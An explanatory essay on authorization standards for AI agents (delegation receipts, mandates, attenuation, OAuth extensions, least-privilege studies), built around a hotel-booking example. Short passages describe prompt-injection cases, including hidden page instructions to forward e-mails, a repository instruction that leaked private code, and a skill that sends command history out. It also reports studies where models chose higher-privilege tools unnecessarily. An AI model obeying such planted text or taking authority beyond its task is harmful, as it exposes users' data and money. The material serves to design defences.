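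A model commitment would detect when an operator gets Ana's approval for a careful, expensive model and then runs a cheap one. But it would also interrupt her whenever the operator fixed a typo in the prompt. The hotel can't inspect the operator's servers, and relying on the operator's word would defeat the purpose, so it needs a measurement from tamper-resistant hardware. DRP has another optional field for that measurement.

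Tying the permission to a key is probably enough for a hotel booking, but a company that tested one version of a model before letting it pay invoices has more reason to tie the permission to that version.

### Passing on less authority

Ana's assistant may use one agent to search and another to book. The usual rule is that the recipient can do no more than the giver, so authority narrows at each step (the technical literature calls this attenuation). In DRP, Ana signs only the first receipt with her key. An agent that delegates further signs a sub-receipt that refers to Ana's, and the verifier checks that the new scope fits inside hers.

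Under AAE's more detailed rules, an agent can delegate only if the record at the top of the chain sets a maximum depth. The verifier then compares every record with its parent. Suppose the assistant may read and book up to €400 on two booking sites, at most ten times an hour, until 05:00 UTC on Saturday, and the maximum depth is 2.

| Element | Assistant's record | Sub-agent's proposed record | Result |
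|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | read, book | read | Accepted |
| Actions | read, book | read, pay | Rejected: "pay" is new |
| Amount | €400 | €350 | Accepted |
| Amount | €400 | $350 | Rejected: different currency |
| Allowlist | Two sites | One of the two | Accepted |
| Validity window | Ends Saturday, 05:00 | Ends Sunday, 05:00 | Rejected: ends later |
| Rate limit | 10 an hour | 100 a day | Rejected: different window |
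| Depth | Maximum 2 | Third sub-agent in a row | Rejected: depth 3 |

The sub-agent's record must also repeat every required constraint, because dropping the €400 ceiling or marking it optional would broaden the authority. The chain expires as soon as any record in it does, and revoking a parent invalidates every record below it.

Kroehl's draft contradicts itself on currencies. One passage lets a verifier convert dollars to euros if it has configured a conversion policy, and another requires it to reject the record. Two hotels could both follow the draft and reach different decisions about the same sub-agent.

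The rate limit is harder to compare than the other rows. The sub-agent's limit of a hundred actions a day averages about four an hour, which looks narrower than its parent's limit of ten an hour. But the sub-agent could perform all hundred within one hour, which is ten times what its parent may do. By default, AAE avoids this problem by comparing rates only when the time windows are equal. The verifier will therefore also reject some harmless records, such as one that allows ten actions a day, which can never exceed ten in an hour. This is acceptable because a wrong rejection only means the agent has to make another request, while a wrong acceptance could cost Ana money.

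Comparing each child with its parent doesn't prevent several children from overspending together. Say the assistant creates two sub-agents with a limit of €400 each, and each books a €400 room at a different hotel. Each hotel finds that €400 doesn't exceed the €400 limit and accepts, so Ana owes €800. The depth rule doesn't limit how many sub-agents each agent can create. If every agent delegated to three others down to the maximum depth of 2, there would be 1 + 3 + 9 = 13 agents, and one booking by each could bring the total to €5,200.

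Making Ana's record single-use doesn't solve this. A verifier marks only the record that the agent presents as used, and Kroehl forbids the verifier from applying the single-use check to the records above that one. Two sub-agents with separate records can therefore both book at the same hotel under the same single-use parent record.

Kroehl acknowledges that AAE's limits bound each transfer, "never their sum". He leaves running totals out of the part of AAE that evaluates individual transactions so that a third party can recompute the verifier's decision from the record and the transaction alone.

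The assistant could instead give each sub-agent €200. Neither could then book a €300 room, and no hotel could confirm the split, because each hotel sees only its own branch of the delegation. In AP2, the verifier returns a signed receipt and the agent reduces the remaining scope of the open mandate, so the agent is responsible for tracking its own spending.

A reliable total needs a counter that all the branches share, perhaps in a service like EMVCo's proposed Intent Services. Zhou and Zhang describe a research system, Bounded Agents, that tracks session history, scope and budgets, but its guarantee assumes that it decides on actions one at a time. If it handled two requests at once, it could check both against the same remaining €400 and approve both, even if together they exceeded that amount.

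### Capability tokens

Capability tokens offer another way to narrow authority. Such a token carries the authority itself, and its holder can add restrictions before passing it on. Google researchers published one of the best-known designs, macaroons, in 2014. A service creates a macaroon by computing a keyed hash (HMAC), which requires a secret key *k*, over the token's identifier. Each holder who adds a condition *c* computes a new hash, using the previous one as the key:

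*s*₀ = HMAC(*k*, id)

*s*₁ = HMAC(*s*₀, *c*₁)

*s*₂ = HMAC(*s*₁, *c*₂)

The holder passes on only the conditions and the latest hash. Someone who receives *s*₂ can add a third condition but can't remove the second, because that would require *s*₁, which nobody can compute from *s*₂. The service has *k*, so it can recompute the whole series to check the token.

Only someone with *k* can do that check, which is a problem for a hotel that didn't create the token. Biscuit, a later design, replaces the shared secret with public-key signatures and expresses conditions in a small logic language. In UCAN, which is closer to AAE, each holder signs a new token for a named recipient and includes the earlier tokens as proof of authority.

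If a macaroon has a limit of a hundred a day and the assistant appends a limit of ten an hour, the verifier enforces both, so nobody has to decide which is narrower. Macaroons don't make cumulative spending easier to control, because two copies of a token with a €400 ceiling still allow €800 in total. Anyone who copies an ordinary macaroon can use it, so it doesn't establish which agent is acting.

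Zhou and Zhang's survey of agent systems includes CAPMAS, which combines macaroons with a step that selects the scope by its meaning. They note that cryptographic narrowing prevents later agents from expanding the permissions, but the initial choice of scope may depend on a model. If that model chooses too broad a scope for Ana's booking, every later signature can still be valid.

### When meaning drifts

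The narrowing rules compare labels, but agents further down a chain may understand a label differently from the person who first agreed to it. Haklidir (2026), in *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems*, examines this in robots that delegate to other robots. The paper represents the consent in effect after step *i* as

*C*ᵢ = *f*ᵢ(*C*ᵢ₋₁, *δ*ᵢ, *ε*ᵢ)

where *f*ᵢ is the way in which agent *i* passes consent on, *δ*ᵢ is the gap between what the delegating agent meant and what the recipient understood, and *ε*ᵢ stands for changes in circumstances since the person agreed. Haklidir intends the equation as notation for thinking about the problem and doesn't claim that anyone can compute it directly.

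Four things make the problem worse for robots, in Haklidir's account. Many physical actions are irreversible, consent goes out of date, later robots lose the context in which the person agreed, and vague language becomes vaguer with each interpretation. A separate formula measures how far the last robot's authority exceeds the original:

Scope creep = 1 − |*C*ₙ ∩ *S*₀| / |*C*ₙ|

Here *S*₀ is the original scope, *C*ₙ is the authority at the end of the chain, and the bars count permitted combinations of action, place and time. If the last robot has four permissions and one is outside the original scope, the score is 0.25. AAE's rules are equivalent to requiring a score of zero at every step.

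Haklidir also proposes a risk score, *Γ*, that determines when a robot has to ask for consent again. It is a weighted average of the action's irreversibility, the time since consent, the length of the chain and the ambiguity of the original words, each on a scale from 0 to 1. In the worked example, a patient agrees to "daily care" from a nursing robot, which passes the delivery of medicine to a pharmacy robot, which passes its administration to a bedside robot. The values are 0.6 for irreversibility, 0.375 for elapsed time (three of a permitted eight hours), 0.6 for chain length (three of at most five links) and 0.3 for ambiguity. Irreversibility has a weight of 0.4 and each of the others 0.2, which gives a total of 0.495. This is above the threshold of 0.45, so the system asks the patient again. Moving a pillow scores 0.215, so the robot can do it without asking again.

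In the medicine case, the length of the chain determines whether the patient is asked. If the first robot had given the medicine itself, the score would have been 0.415 and nobody would have asked the patient. But Haklidir chose the weights and the threshold for illustration, and a threshold of 0.5 would have allowed the three-robot version without asking as well. The score may not be necessary here, because a simple check would show that giving medicine is not among the actions the patient authorized.

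The household example supports the paper's concern better. A resident tells a robot to "keep the house tidy", the robot asks another to clean the kitchen, and the second has a third throw out expired food. Each instruction is a fairly reasonable reading of the one before, yet the resident may never have meant to let robots throw things away. Haklidir would require direct consent for any irreversible action, whatever the score, and would forbid further delegation unless the person had explicitly allowed it.

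Both rules would be useful for Ana even without the formulas, since a sub-agent that properly holds "book" could use it on a non-refundable room. The paper reports no implementation or trial, and its system doesn't yet handle withdrawal of consent. It also compares four EU laws, including the GDPR and the AI Act, and finds that none treats passing consent between agents as a separate problem.

### Whose permission the agent needs

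Ana can pass on only the authority she has, and that authority can change after she signs. DRP can include a hash of the principal's roles and entitlements at the time of signing. If Ana's employer cuts her hotel limit from €250 to €200 on Wednesday, the verifier can detect the mismatch. By default, it still permits the booking but signals that Ana should authorize the agent again. An employer would presumably prefer the optional setting that blocks the booking.

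Other people's interests can also limit Ana's authority. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) points out that an agent inside a messaging account handles messages from people who have delegated nothing to it. Ana may let her assistant summarize her chats, but she can't consent for everyone who wrote to her.

A platform may also refuse agents altogether. Zhang and Xu argue that users should have a qualified "delegation right" to let an automated proxy exercise privileges they already hold in an account. The user can revoke the delegation, remains the account holder and can't grant more than the account allows. The right concerns only how someone uses an account, so it doesn't entitle an agent to bypass security or harvest data.

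The argument is mainly about investment. If a shop can block agents at will, it can wait until users and operators have adapted an assistant to its site, then shut the assistant out or demand a share of the benefit. Users and operators who expect this will invest less. An unconditional right for users to bring agents to the site would remove the threat, but operators would not bear all the costs of fraud, overloaded servers or leaked data.

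Zhang and Xu propose "certified delegation", under which a platform could refuse agents that don't meet verifiable standards for authorization, revocation, auditing and security, but could not refuse an agent that meets them merely because it is automated. This reduces economic losses in their simulations, but they chose the parameters to illustrate the model, so the results don't estimate the effect in any real market.

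Amazon holds that the platform decides whether an agent may use its site. Its terms of service require agents to identify themselves and keep to the public parts of the site, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, whose Comet browser shops for users inside their accounts. In the complaint, which the blog Educated Guesswork quotes, Amazon claims a right "to know and control who is accessing its private servers". Perplexity answers that an agent inherits its user's permissions. Digital Watch's *Perplexity’s Comet hits Amazon’s policy wall* reports that Amazon compares agents to delivery and travel intermediaries, which identify themselves.

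In March 2026, a district court ordered Perplexity to stop, but the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, vacated the order on 4 August. The outcome depended heavily on the design of Comet, as National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website* explains. The browser runs on the user's computer and sends screenshots to Perplexity, whose servers return instructions without contacting Amazon's. On those facts, the court concluded that the user was the one accessing Amazon's computers. It described the agent as "a tool, not a person" for purposes of the anti-hacking law, according to Mondaq's *Who's Really At The Keyboard?* (2026), but left room for claims based on contract and terms of service. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left its ruling in place on 10 September.

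Ten days later, Bishop (2026) reported in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* that Amazon had blocked a second company's agent, Meta's Muse, which launched on 8 September. Amazon had first asked Meta to remove Amazon's site from the assistant. It complained that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' credentials. According to Engadget's *Amazon bars Meta's Muse AI from shopping on its site*, Meta maintains that it stores the credentials securely and that Muse can use them without seeing them.

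The Perplexity ruling may not help Meta much. Digital Trends' *Amazon just kicked Meta’s AI shopper out of the digital mall* reports that Muse runs in a secure virtual machine. If that machine is on Meta's servers, Meta's computers may be contacting Amazon directly, whereas Perplexity's did not.

Amazon's own external shopping feature identifies itself and lets brands opt out. But TechCentral.ie's *Amazon blocks shoppers who use Meta’s latest AI agent* reports that Amazon admits no outside agents to its store, so Muse would not have gained entry by identifying itself. Operators therefore have a reason to prefer impersonation, since an honest "act" claim makes an agent easier to block. Certified delegation would weaken that incentive by giving agents that identify themselves some protection.

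Without such a rule, even a perfect record from Ana doesn't oblige a hotel to deal with her assistant. AP2 includes an error code, `mandates_not_supported`, for a verifier that won't accept mandates for an action. The assistant can then fall back on a process without an agent, where Ana books the room herself.

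## Which actions are allowed

The record has to name the permitted actions, because the hotel can't tell whether to carry out a request just from knowing that it comes from Ana's assistant. An action consists of an operation, such as "cancel", and the resource it affects. The record has to name both, because cancelling a hotel reservation is very different from cancelling Ana's credit card.

On Monday the assistant hasn't found a room yet, so the record can only name action classes, such as booking a hotel room. On Wednesday the hotel receives a request for a specific booking, such as a double room for three nights from 14 December at €380 in total, and has to decide whether that booking belongs to a class in the record.

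### From scopes to typed objects

In OAuth, each service decides which actions its scopes allow, and a single scope can allow many. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a coding assistant that connects to GitHub through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for agents to find and call tools. GitHub's `repo` scope lets the assistant use roughly 40 tools, including 16 that can make changes, on every repository the user can access. To summarize the open issues in one repository, the assistant needs only two read-only tools. GitHub also offers narrower tokens that allow only reading in a single repository, but such a token would be insufficient if the user next asked the assistant to fix a failing build, which requires writing code.

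Scopes can also cover more data than an app needs. *OAuthHub* (2026), an analysis of apps that connect to Google accounts, suggests that apps have to fetch raw data and filter it themselves because Google's scopes aren't granular enough. For example, an assistant that needs only Ana's flight confirmation has to get permission to read her mail.

In 2023 the IETF published Rich Authorization Requests (RFC 9396), which let an application ask for permission with JSON objects instead of labels. Each object has a type, which determines what else it may contain, and the standard suggests common fields for locations, actions and kinds of data. Once Ana's assistant has found a hotel, it could send this request:

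```json
[
  {
    "type": "https://travel.example/hotel-booking",
    "locations": ["https://lisbon-hotel.example/api"],
    "actions": ["read", "book"],
    "datatypes": ["availability", "reservation"]
  }
]
```

An object's common fields combine, so the request covers every listed action on every listed kind of data at every listed location. That does no harm here, since "book availability" means nothing. But suppose the assistant also asks to read Ana's loyalty profile and change the dates of her reservation by adding "loyalty-profile" to the data and "change" to the actions. The request would then also cover changing her loyalty profile. Two separate objects would avoid this.

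RFC 9396 requires the authorization server, which issues the tokens, to refuse any type it doesn't know, so a misspelt type fails safely. Whoever defines the type, not the standard, decides what "book" means, so another hotel could publish a type in which "book" includes charging the card immediately.

Liu, Zhu and Krishnan (2026), in *Agent Operation Authorization*, do without a list of actions. Their agent proposes a rule in Rego, a general language for writing policies, and the service runs the rule to decide on each request. In their example, the user approves the text "Add items under $50 to cart", and the rule is:

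```
allow { input.transaction.amount <= 50.0 }
```

The rule checks the amount but doesn't specify an action, so unless something else in the system prevented it, the agent could buy a $40 item that the user only agreed to put in the cart. A general policy language doesn't require the writer to specify an action, whereas AAE makes it a required field.

### AAE's list of actions and its grants

In AAE, the required `actions` list limits which actions an agent may take. Optional "grants" set conditions on particular actions in the list but can't add new ones. A verifier that can't evaluate grants must reject the whole record rather than rely on the list alone, because otherwise an agent could avoid the conditions by going to a less capable verifier.

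Suppose Ana is happy with any refundable room up to €400 but wants the assistant to ask before it takes a non-refundable one. Her list contains "read" and "book", and the grants could look like this:

```json
"grants": [
  {
    "action_binding": "sha256:<hash for a refundable room>",
    "type_fields": ["verb", "object", "rate"],
    "disposition": "allow",
    "constraints": [
      { "type": "range", "field": "amount", "lo": 0, "hi": 400 }
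    ]
  },
  {
    "action_binding": "sha256:<hash for a non-refundable room>",
    "type_fields": ["verb", "object", "rate"],
    "disposition": "hold",
    "constraints": []
  }
]
```

The action binding ties each grant to one action type. For the refundable room, that type is `{"verb": "book", "object": "hotel-room", "rate": "refundable"}`, and the binding is

SHA-256(tag ‖ canonical JSON of the action type)

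The tag is a fixed string that distinguishes this hash from AAE's other hashes. Canonical JSON puts the fields in a fixed order without extra spaces, so everyone who hashes the same object gets the same result. When a request arrives, the hotel hashes the action part of the request and looks for a grant with the same hash.

The request includes amounts and recipients next to the action, outside the hashed part, and the constraints limit them. If the price were hashed, bookings at €380 and €381 would have different hashes, and Ana would need a separate grant for every price.

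One drawback is that the grant's four required fields include the hash but not the readable action type, so Ana can't see what a grant with only those fields allows. The hotel also can't tell which action an unfamiliar hash stands for, which makes it hard to follow Kroehl's rule that a verifier must reject any record whose grants go beyond the list. Hotels and issuers also have to use identical words. If the assistant sends "room" where the issuer wrote "hotel-room", the hotel refuses, although that is safer than a wrong booking.

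A grant can allow an action, hold it for approval or forbid it. The hotel proceeds in this order:

1. It hashes the requested action and refuses if it can't.
2. It selects the grants whose field names match the request's, here "verb", "object" and "rate". If there are none, it refuses.
3. Of these, it keeps the grants with a matching hash. If there are none, it refuses.
4. If any remaining grant says "forbid", it refuses without looking at that grant's constraints.
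5. Otherwise it goes through the remaining grants in the order in which they appear and stops at the first one whose constraints all hold. "Allow" permits the booking, and "hold" leaves it pending.
6. If no grant's constraints hold, it refuses.

Under Ana's grants, the hotel accepts the refundable room at €380, puts a non-refundable one at €300 on hold and refuses a refundable one at €540. If she wants to decide about expensive refundable rooms herself, the issuer can add a "hold" grant without a price ceiling after the "allow" grant. If the "hold" grant came first, it would apply to every refundable room, and Ana would have to decide even about the one at €380.

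If an issuer tries to ban refundable rooms above €600 with a "forbid" grant and a price range, the hotel ignores the range and refuses all refundable rooms. Ana's record has a less obvious mistake in that "read" is on the list but neither grant covers it. A hotel that follows the procedure therefore refuses to let the assistant look up availability.

### DRP's permissions and prohibitions

In DRP, each action is a pair of an operation and a resource, and Nelson bans natural language from both fields. A receipt has a list of allowed actions and a list of denied ones. The verifier permits an action only if it is on the allowed list and not on the denied list. A denied entry therefore only matters when an allowed entry is broad enough to cover the same action, for example if Ana lets the assistant change her calendars but not the one she shares with her family.

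The receipt also contains "boundaries", prohibitions that the operator cannot waive. If Ana's receipt prohibits prepaid rates and the operator tells the assistant on Wednesday to prefer a partner hotel's prepaid rooms, the prohibition still applies.

The list of boundaries must not be empty. Nelson recommends `deny:write:*`, `deny:delete:*` and `deny:execute:*` as a default, and explains that these apply only to resources that the allowed list doesn't mention. The strings don't include that exception, so a program that took the asterisk literally would refuse the booking that Ana had allowed.

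If the assistant later needs to take another action, such as cancelling an earlier reservation, DRP provides for a "micro-receipt" that covers only that action and refers to the original receipt. This seems better than giving the assistant general permission to cancel things in case it needs to.

### What the verbs mean

Kroehl lets verifiers define their own action names but supplies six base verbs. The table compares these verbs with DRP's operations and two existing systems that Parkinson and colleagues describe.

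| Vocabulary | Classes |
|---|---|
| AAE | read, write, delete, pay, invoke, delegate |
| DRP | read, write, delete, execute |
| Amazon Web Services | List, Read, Tagging, Write, Permissions management |
| GitHub repository roles | Read, Triage, Write, Maintain, Admin |

Only AAE has a verb for payments. Unlike AAE, Amazon Web Services separates permission changes from other writes. In AAE, "write" means creating or modifying state, so an assistant that may write to Ana's calendar could also make the calendar public.

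Moving a message to the bin could count as a write or a delete. AAE defines "delete" as removing state, and the message still exists, which suggests "write". Google treats it this way in Gmail, where the `gmail.modify` permission covers moving messages to the bin but not deleting them permanently. However, Gmail empties the bin after 30 days, so an assistant with only that permission can still get rid of any message by binning it and waiting. Ana probably cares most about whether she can get the message back, which neither "write" nor "delete" specifies.

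An e-mail can also commit Ana to a payment. Suppose a hotel writes, "Double room, €540, non-refundable. Reply to accept," and the assistant replies that Ana accepts. No money moves, so the reply does not count as "pay", which AAE defines as initiating a payment or financial transfer. Yet Ana may well owe €540, even if she left "pay" out of the record to stop the assistant from spending her money. An industry could add a verb such as "commit" for actions that create an obligation, but the mail service would have to interpret each message to know when the verb applied. It is more practical to hold all e-mails to sellers until Ana approves them.

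"Invoke", which means calling an external API or service, is the least clear of the six verbs because almost everything the assistant does online, including reading and paying, involves such a call. If permission to invoke a booking service covered everything the service can do, the other verbs would be redundant. On the narrower reading, "invoke" permits only the call, and each effect of the call needs its own verb. Zhou and Zhang's survey supports this reading, since it treats each boundary between systems as a separate decision. For example, permission to read a document need not include permission to transmit it.

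The narrow reading only works if someone knows what the call will do. For example, the hotel's booking service may pass Ana's name to a loyalty partner that never sees her record. DRP helps a little with an optional field containing a hash of the tool descriptions available to the agent when the user signed. If a tool's description changes afterwards, verification fails. But the hash can't be used to detect a description that was wrong from the start.

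Kroehl's travel example uses the verb "book", which isn't a base verb. He recommends that industries publish their vocabularies as versioned documents at stable web addresses, but his draft creates no central registry, so two travel vocabularies could define "book" differently. Citing the exact vocabulary in the record would make clear which definition applies. The example instead contains the text "travel-vertical", which has the same weakness he criticizes in OAuth scopes.

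### Effects and combinations that no verb covers

AAE defines "read" as retrieving information without side effects. But when the assistant searches for rooms in Lisbon from 14 to 17 December, it reveals to the travel site when Ana will be away from home. A web address can also contain data, so an agent could disclose her passport number just by opening a page.

*SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a clearer case among agent "skills", which are packages of instructions and code that extend what an agent can do. One skill tracks focused work sessions. If the user asks for a graph of the last seven days, the agent only needs to read local records. But the skill also instructs it to send the report to an outside recipient on Telegram and to collect network settings and traces of the user's command history for transmission. A record that allowed "read" and "invoke" would not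 clearly exclude these extra actions.

Permissions that are harmless separately can also be dangerous together. Ana might let her assistant read her e-mail, read hotel websites and send messages. If a hotel's page contains hidden instructions to forward her last ten e-mails to a stranger, the assistant can comply only because it has all three permissions. Parkinson and colleagues cite a report of a similar attack on GitHub, in which an instruction in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish them.

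They propose that no agent should combine untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to communicate externally or change things within one session. A property would stay attached to the session even after the permission ended, because the agent still has what it read. Additional permissions would also cost the agent more of a limited budget as it came closer to the forbidden combination. The price multiplier is

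*s* = 1 / (1 − *φ*)

where *φ* is the share of the combination that the session already has. With one of the three properties the multiplier is 1.5, with two it is 3, and the system refuses the last property outright. This is a proposal, and the paper leaves open how well it would work.

AAE's grants can't express such a rule, because the verifier evaluates each transaction separately. The hotel couldn't apply the rule anyway, since it doesn't see the assistant reading Ana's e-mail. The check has to happen somewhere that all the assistant's requests pass through.

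### How finely to divide actions

Ana could review five broad classes in a few seconds, but "Write" covers both correcting a typo and overwriting a contract. Detailed permissions say more and are far harder to review. Microsoft Graph, the interface to services such as Outlook and Teams, has 919 named permissions. (How people review permissions is a problem of its own.)

Software might select an agent's permissions for each task. According to *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026), companies settled for permissions based on job role because nobody could change an employee's access for every task. An agent's task arrives as text, so a program can work out the permissions when it assigns the work, provided it interprets the text correctly.

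Even a correct interpretation may not lead to a single answer. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, studied the tables in which Microsoft and Google list the operations that each permission allows. One sufficient set of permissions is smaller than another if everything it allows is also allowed by the other, plus something more on the other side. Often neither set is smaller in this sense. To read the metadata of a project in BigQuery, Google's data-analysis service, an agent can use either of two permissions:

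| Permission | Methods allowed | Services reached | Methods that change data or settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| `bigquery` | 286 | 10 | 144 |
| `cloud-platform.read-only` | 565 | 27 | 61 |

The first reaches less, and the second changes less. (The count of changes depends largely on each method's HTTP verb, so some of the 61 in the "read-only" permission may be harmless.)

Xu found no unique smallest set of permissions for 29.8% to 33.3% of the Microsoft tasks, depending on the type of access, and for 3.2% of the Google tasks. The tasks were derived from the structure of the tables, not from deployed agents, so these rates don't measure how often agents face this choice. But the options can differ greatly in how much they allow. For editing a message in a Teams channel, one minimal option allows 6 operations and another allows 265. Microsoft's own four-level risk scale often misses such differences.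 For example, it gives its highest level to two alternative permissions, one that reaches 355 endpoints and one that reaches 11.

Xu offered six frontier models minimal and larger permission options and told them to grant as little extra authority as possible. They picked a minimal option in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions. But in 22.1%, another option was at least as good on all four of the paper's risk measures and better on at least one. Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the permission.

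For Ana, the best compromise is probably a short list of classes that describe consequences, such as "make a refundable booking". A published vocabulary could then map each class to detailed permissions, so she doesn't have to.

### How much excess authority agents have

The 2026 studies mostly measure things like what installed skills do, which tools models choose and how long permissions last. The ideal study would instead compare the permissions that deployed agents hold with the ones they use.

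Wu and colleagues come closest to measuring agents in the field. They collected 110,046 skills from public marketplaces and kept 68,312 after removing duplicates and unavailable ones. Their software flagged suspicious actions in 8,328 skills, generated user tasks for them, and checked whether each task authorized the action and still succeeded without it. It confirmed excess authority in 6,590 skills, or 9.6% of those kept. On 200 hand-labelled skills, half of them over-privileged, the software achieved an F1 score of 94.53%, a measure that reflects both missed cases and false alarms. If the share of over-privileged skills in the marketplaces is closer to one in ten, false alarms would make up a larger part of the confirmed cases than in the test.

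*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) measured how agents choose among tools they already have. Each of the 544 simulated scenarios offered three tools with lower privileges and three with higher ones, and any of the six could complete the task. The lower-privilege tools sometimes failed for reasons unrelated to privilege, such as a connection error. Six of the eleven models used a higher-privilege tool unnecessarily in more than 30% of scenarios. The highest rate was 64.9%, for the small model Qwen3-8B, while GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet stayed below 10%. Failures made unnecessary use of higher-privilege tools more common. GPT-5.2 chose one immediately in 5 scenarios, in 13 after trying one lower-privilege tool, and in 35 after trying two. All these models have newer successors, which may behave differently.

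One cause, identified by another benchmark, *FORTIS* (2026), is that when a request concerns several items, models tend to choose a tool that works across all resources, even though they could use a single-item tool repeatedly.

Training can reduce excess-authority errors. In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, Tu and Tu (2026) trained a small model on 1,500 tasks with a penalty for unnecessary privileges. On 500 new tasks, the rate of these errors fell from 4.56% to 0.79%. Tu and Tu still recommend permission checks outside the model.

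An agent can also have too much authority because it keeps permissions it no longer needs. *CreepScope* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds up the permissions that an agent has but doesn't need at each step. Suppose Ana's assistant searches for a room, books it and e-mails her the confirmation, and each step needs a different permission. If the assistant has all three permissions throughout, the total is 2 + 2 + 2 = 6. If it receives each permission when it first needs it and keeps it, the total is 0 + 1 + 2 = 3. If each permission ends with its step, the total is 0.

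In twelve workflows that Yu and colleagues constructed, the average score was 26 when the agent had the task's permissions throughout, 13 when it received them as needed, and 117.33 when it had every permission in the relevant field. Permissions that ended with each step scored zero by design, because the researchers gave the system the exact requirements of each step. They also gave a small model a mail task in which an untrusted message asked it to send a second e-mail. That e-mail went out in all nine runs in which the model still had permission to send, and in none of the three in which the permission had expired.

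Two larger surveys show how little some services disclose or check. *Lost in Permissions* (Longo, Verna et al., 2026) examined over 8,000 third-party applications for Microsoft 365 and found that only 1,069 published both a description and their permissions. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) covers 7,973 active servers that offer tools to agents over the internet. Of these, 30.45% used OAuth. Another 40.55% required no authentication, so anyone could call their tools, whether or not an authorization record allowed it.

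### Extend OAuth or define a new record

People who work on these standards disagree about whether permissions for agents belong in OAuth. At a meeting of the IETF's OAuth working group on 1 June, George Fletcher counted 32 drafts on agents and delegation from the previous six months, according to IETF's *Minutes interim-2026-oauth-03* (2026). He had asked Claude to find and evaluate them, since there were too many for one person to read. Another participant complained that the group was looking at solutions without agreeing on the problem.

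The case for extending OAuth is mainly practical. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), written by employees of companies including Amazon Web Services, OpenAI and Okta, proposes applying widely deployed standards to agents instead of inventing protocols. *OAuth Profile for Delegated AI Agent Authorization* (Kumar, 2026) covers consent, restricted tokens and narrowing without defining new token claims or endpoints. At the June meeting, Kasselman said that existing systems could be improved quickly, while replacing infrastructure could take nearly a decade.

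Dick Hardt, who edited the OAuth 2.0 specification, told the same meeting that OAuth doesn't have the right foundation for what agents need. He is developing a separate protocol, and he reported three deployments with four more on the way. Hardt (2026), in *AAuth Protocol*, supports several arrangements between agents and services and treats the governance of agents as a separate layer. His position is less radical than it sounds, since an earlier version, *AAuth* (2026), presents the protocol as a complement to OAuth and accepts fixed scopes where they work well. (An expired proposal with the same name, Rosenberg and White (2025), in *AAuth*, was an extension of OAuth.)

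Nelson's objection that the operator controls the user's grant applies to Rich Authorization Requests as well as scopes. In *Agent Authorization use cases and gap analysis*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) also find fundamental mismatches between OAuth and agents, but they want to fix them with new extensions.

Naming actions is a fairly weak reason to create a new format, because RFC 9396 already allows typed objects of any complexity, and someone could define a type that contains AAE's grants. OAuth also works well if Ana has an account with a travel site whose authorization server can ask for her approval and issue the token. The case for a new format is stronger when the verifier, such as a hotel, has no connection to that server and needs a record it can check for itself. With either approach, someone still has to define what the action "book" means.

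The working group hasn't settled the matter. *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* (Flanagan, 2026) reports that the group held a series of meetings in September to examine whether OAuth's old assumptions still hold, and scheduled more for October.

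## Conditions and purposes

A record that lets the assistant book a hotel room doesn't stop it from booking a €900 suite. For that, the record needs conditions, which the drafts call constraints. How hard a condition is to check depends on what the verifier has to know:

| Condition | What the verifier has to know |
|---|---|
| At most €400, at one of three hotels | The request |
| One booking only | Earlier requests under the same record |
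| Only if the conference is still going ahead | Something outside the transaction |
| Read Ana's mail only to find the conference dates | Why the assistant is reading it |

### From an open mandate to a closed one

AP2 has a detailed procedure for the first kind of condition. Suppose the assistant finds three suitable hotels on Monday evening. Their prices change daily, so Ana lets the assistant choose the hotel and the moment, and she won't be at a screen when it does. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the booking would go like this:

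1. The assistant drafts an open checkout mandate, which limits what it may buy, and an open payment mandate, which limits how it may pay. Both must contain the assistant's public key.
2. The trusted surface shows Ana the contents and signs them when she approves.
3. On Wednesday the assistant puts together a booking at one of the hotels. The hotel returns a finished checkout with the room, dates and price, signed with the hotel's own key.
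4. The assistant writes two closed mandates and signs them with its key. The checkout mandate contains the hotel's signed checkout and a hash of it. The payment mandate contains the amount, the payee, the card and the same hash.
5. The credential provider, the company that supplies the card details for the purchase, checks the payment mandate before it releases them. The hotel checks the checkout mandate before it completes the booking.

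Each verifier receives both the open and closed mandates. It first follows the signatures from Ana's approval to the assistant's key, then confirms that the closed mandate repeats any values fixed in the open one, and finally evaluates every constraint. AP2 requires deterministic code for these checks, even if the hotel uses a language model to talk to the assistant.

If Ana had been at her screen on Wednesday, she could have seen the actual room and price and approved the closed mandates herself, so there would have been no constraints to evaluate.

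### Ana's booking as constraints

Suppose Ana has explained that €400 is for the whole stay and that she doesn't want to pay before she arrives. In the constraint types from AP2's *Payment Mandate*, with placeholders for the longer values, her open payment mandate would contain:

```json
{
  "vct": "mandate.payment.open.1",
  "constraints": [
    { "type": "payment.amount_range",
      "currency": "EUR", "max": 40000 },
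    { "type": "payment.allowed_payees",
      "allowed": ["<hotel A>", "<hotel B>", "<hotel C>"] },
    { "type": "payment.allowed_payment_instruments",
      "allowed": ["<Ana's card>"] },
    { "type": "payment.execution_date",
      "not_before": "2026-12-14T00:00:00Z" },
    { "type": "payment.reference",
      "conditional_transaction_id": "<hash of the open checkout mandate>" }
  ],
  "cnf": "<the assistant's public key>"
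}
```

The open checkout mandate limits the room:

```json
{
  "vct": "mandate.checkout.open.1",
  "constraints": [
    { "type": "checkout.line_items",
      "items": [{
        "id": "line_1",
        "quantity": 1,
        "acceptable_items": [
          { "id": "A-double-flex-1214-3n",
            "title": "Double room, 14-17 Dec, free cancellation" },
          "<one room each at hotels B and C>"
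        ]
      }] },
    { "type": "checkout.allowed_merchants",
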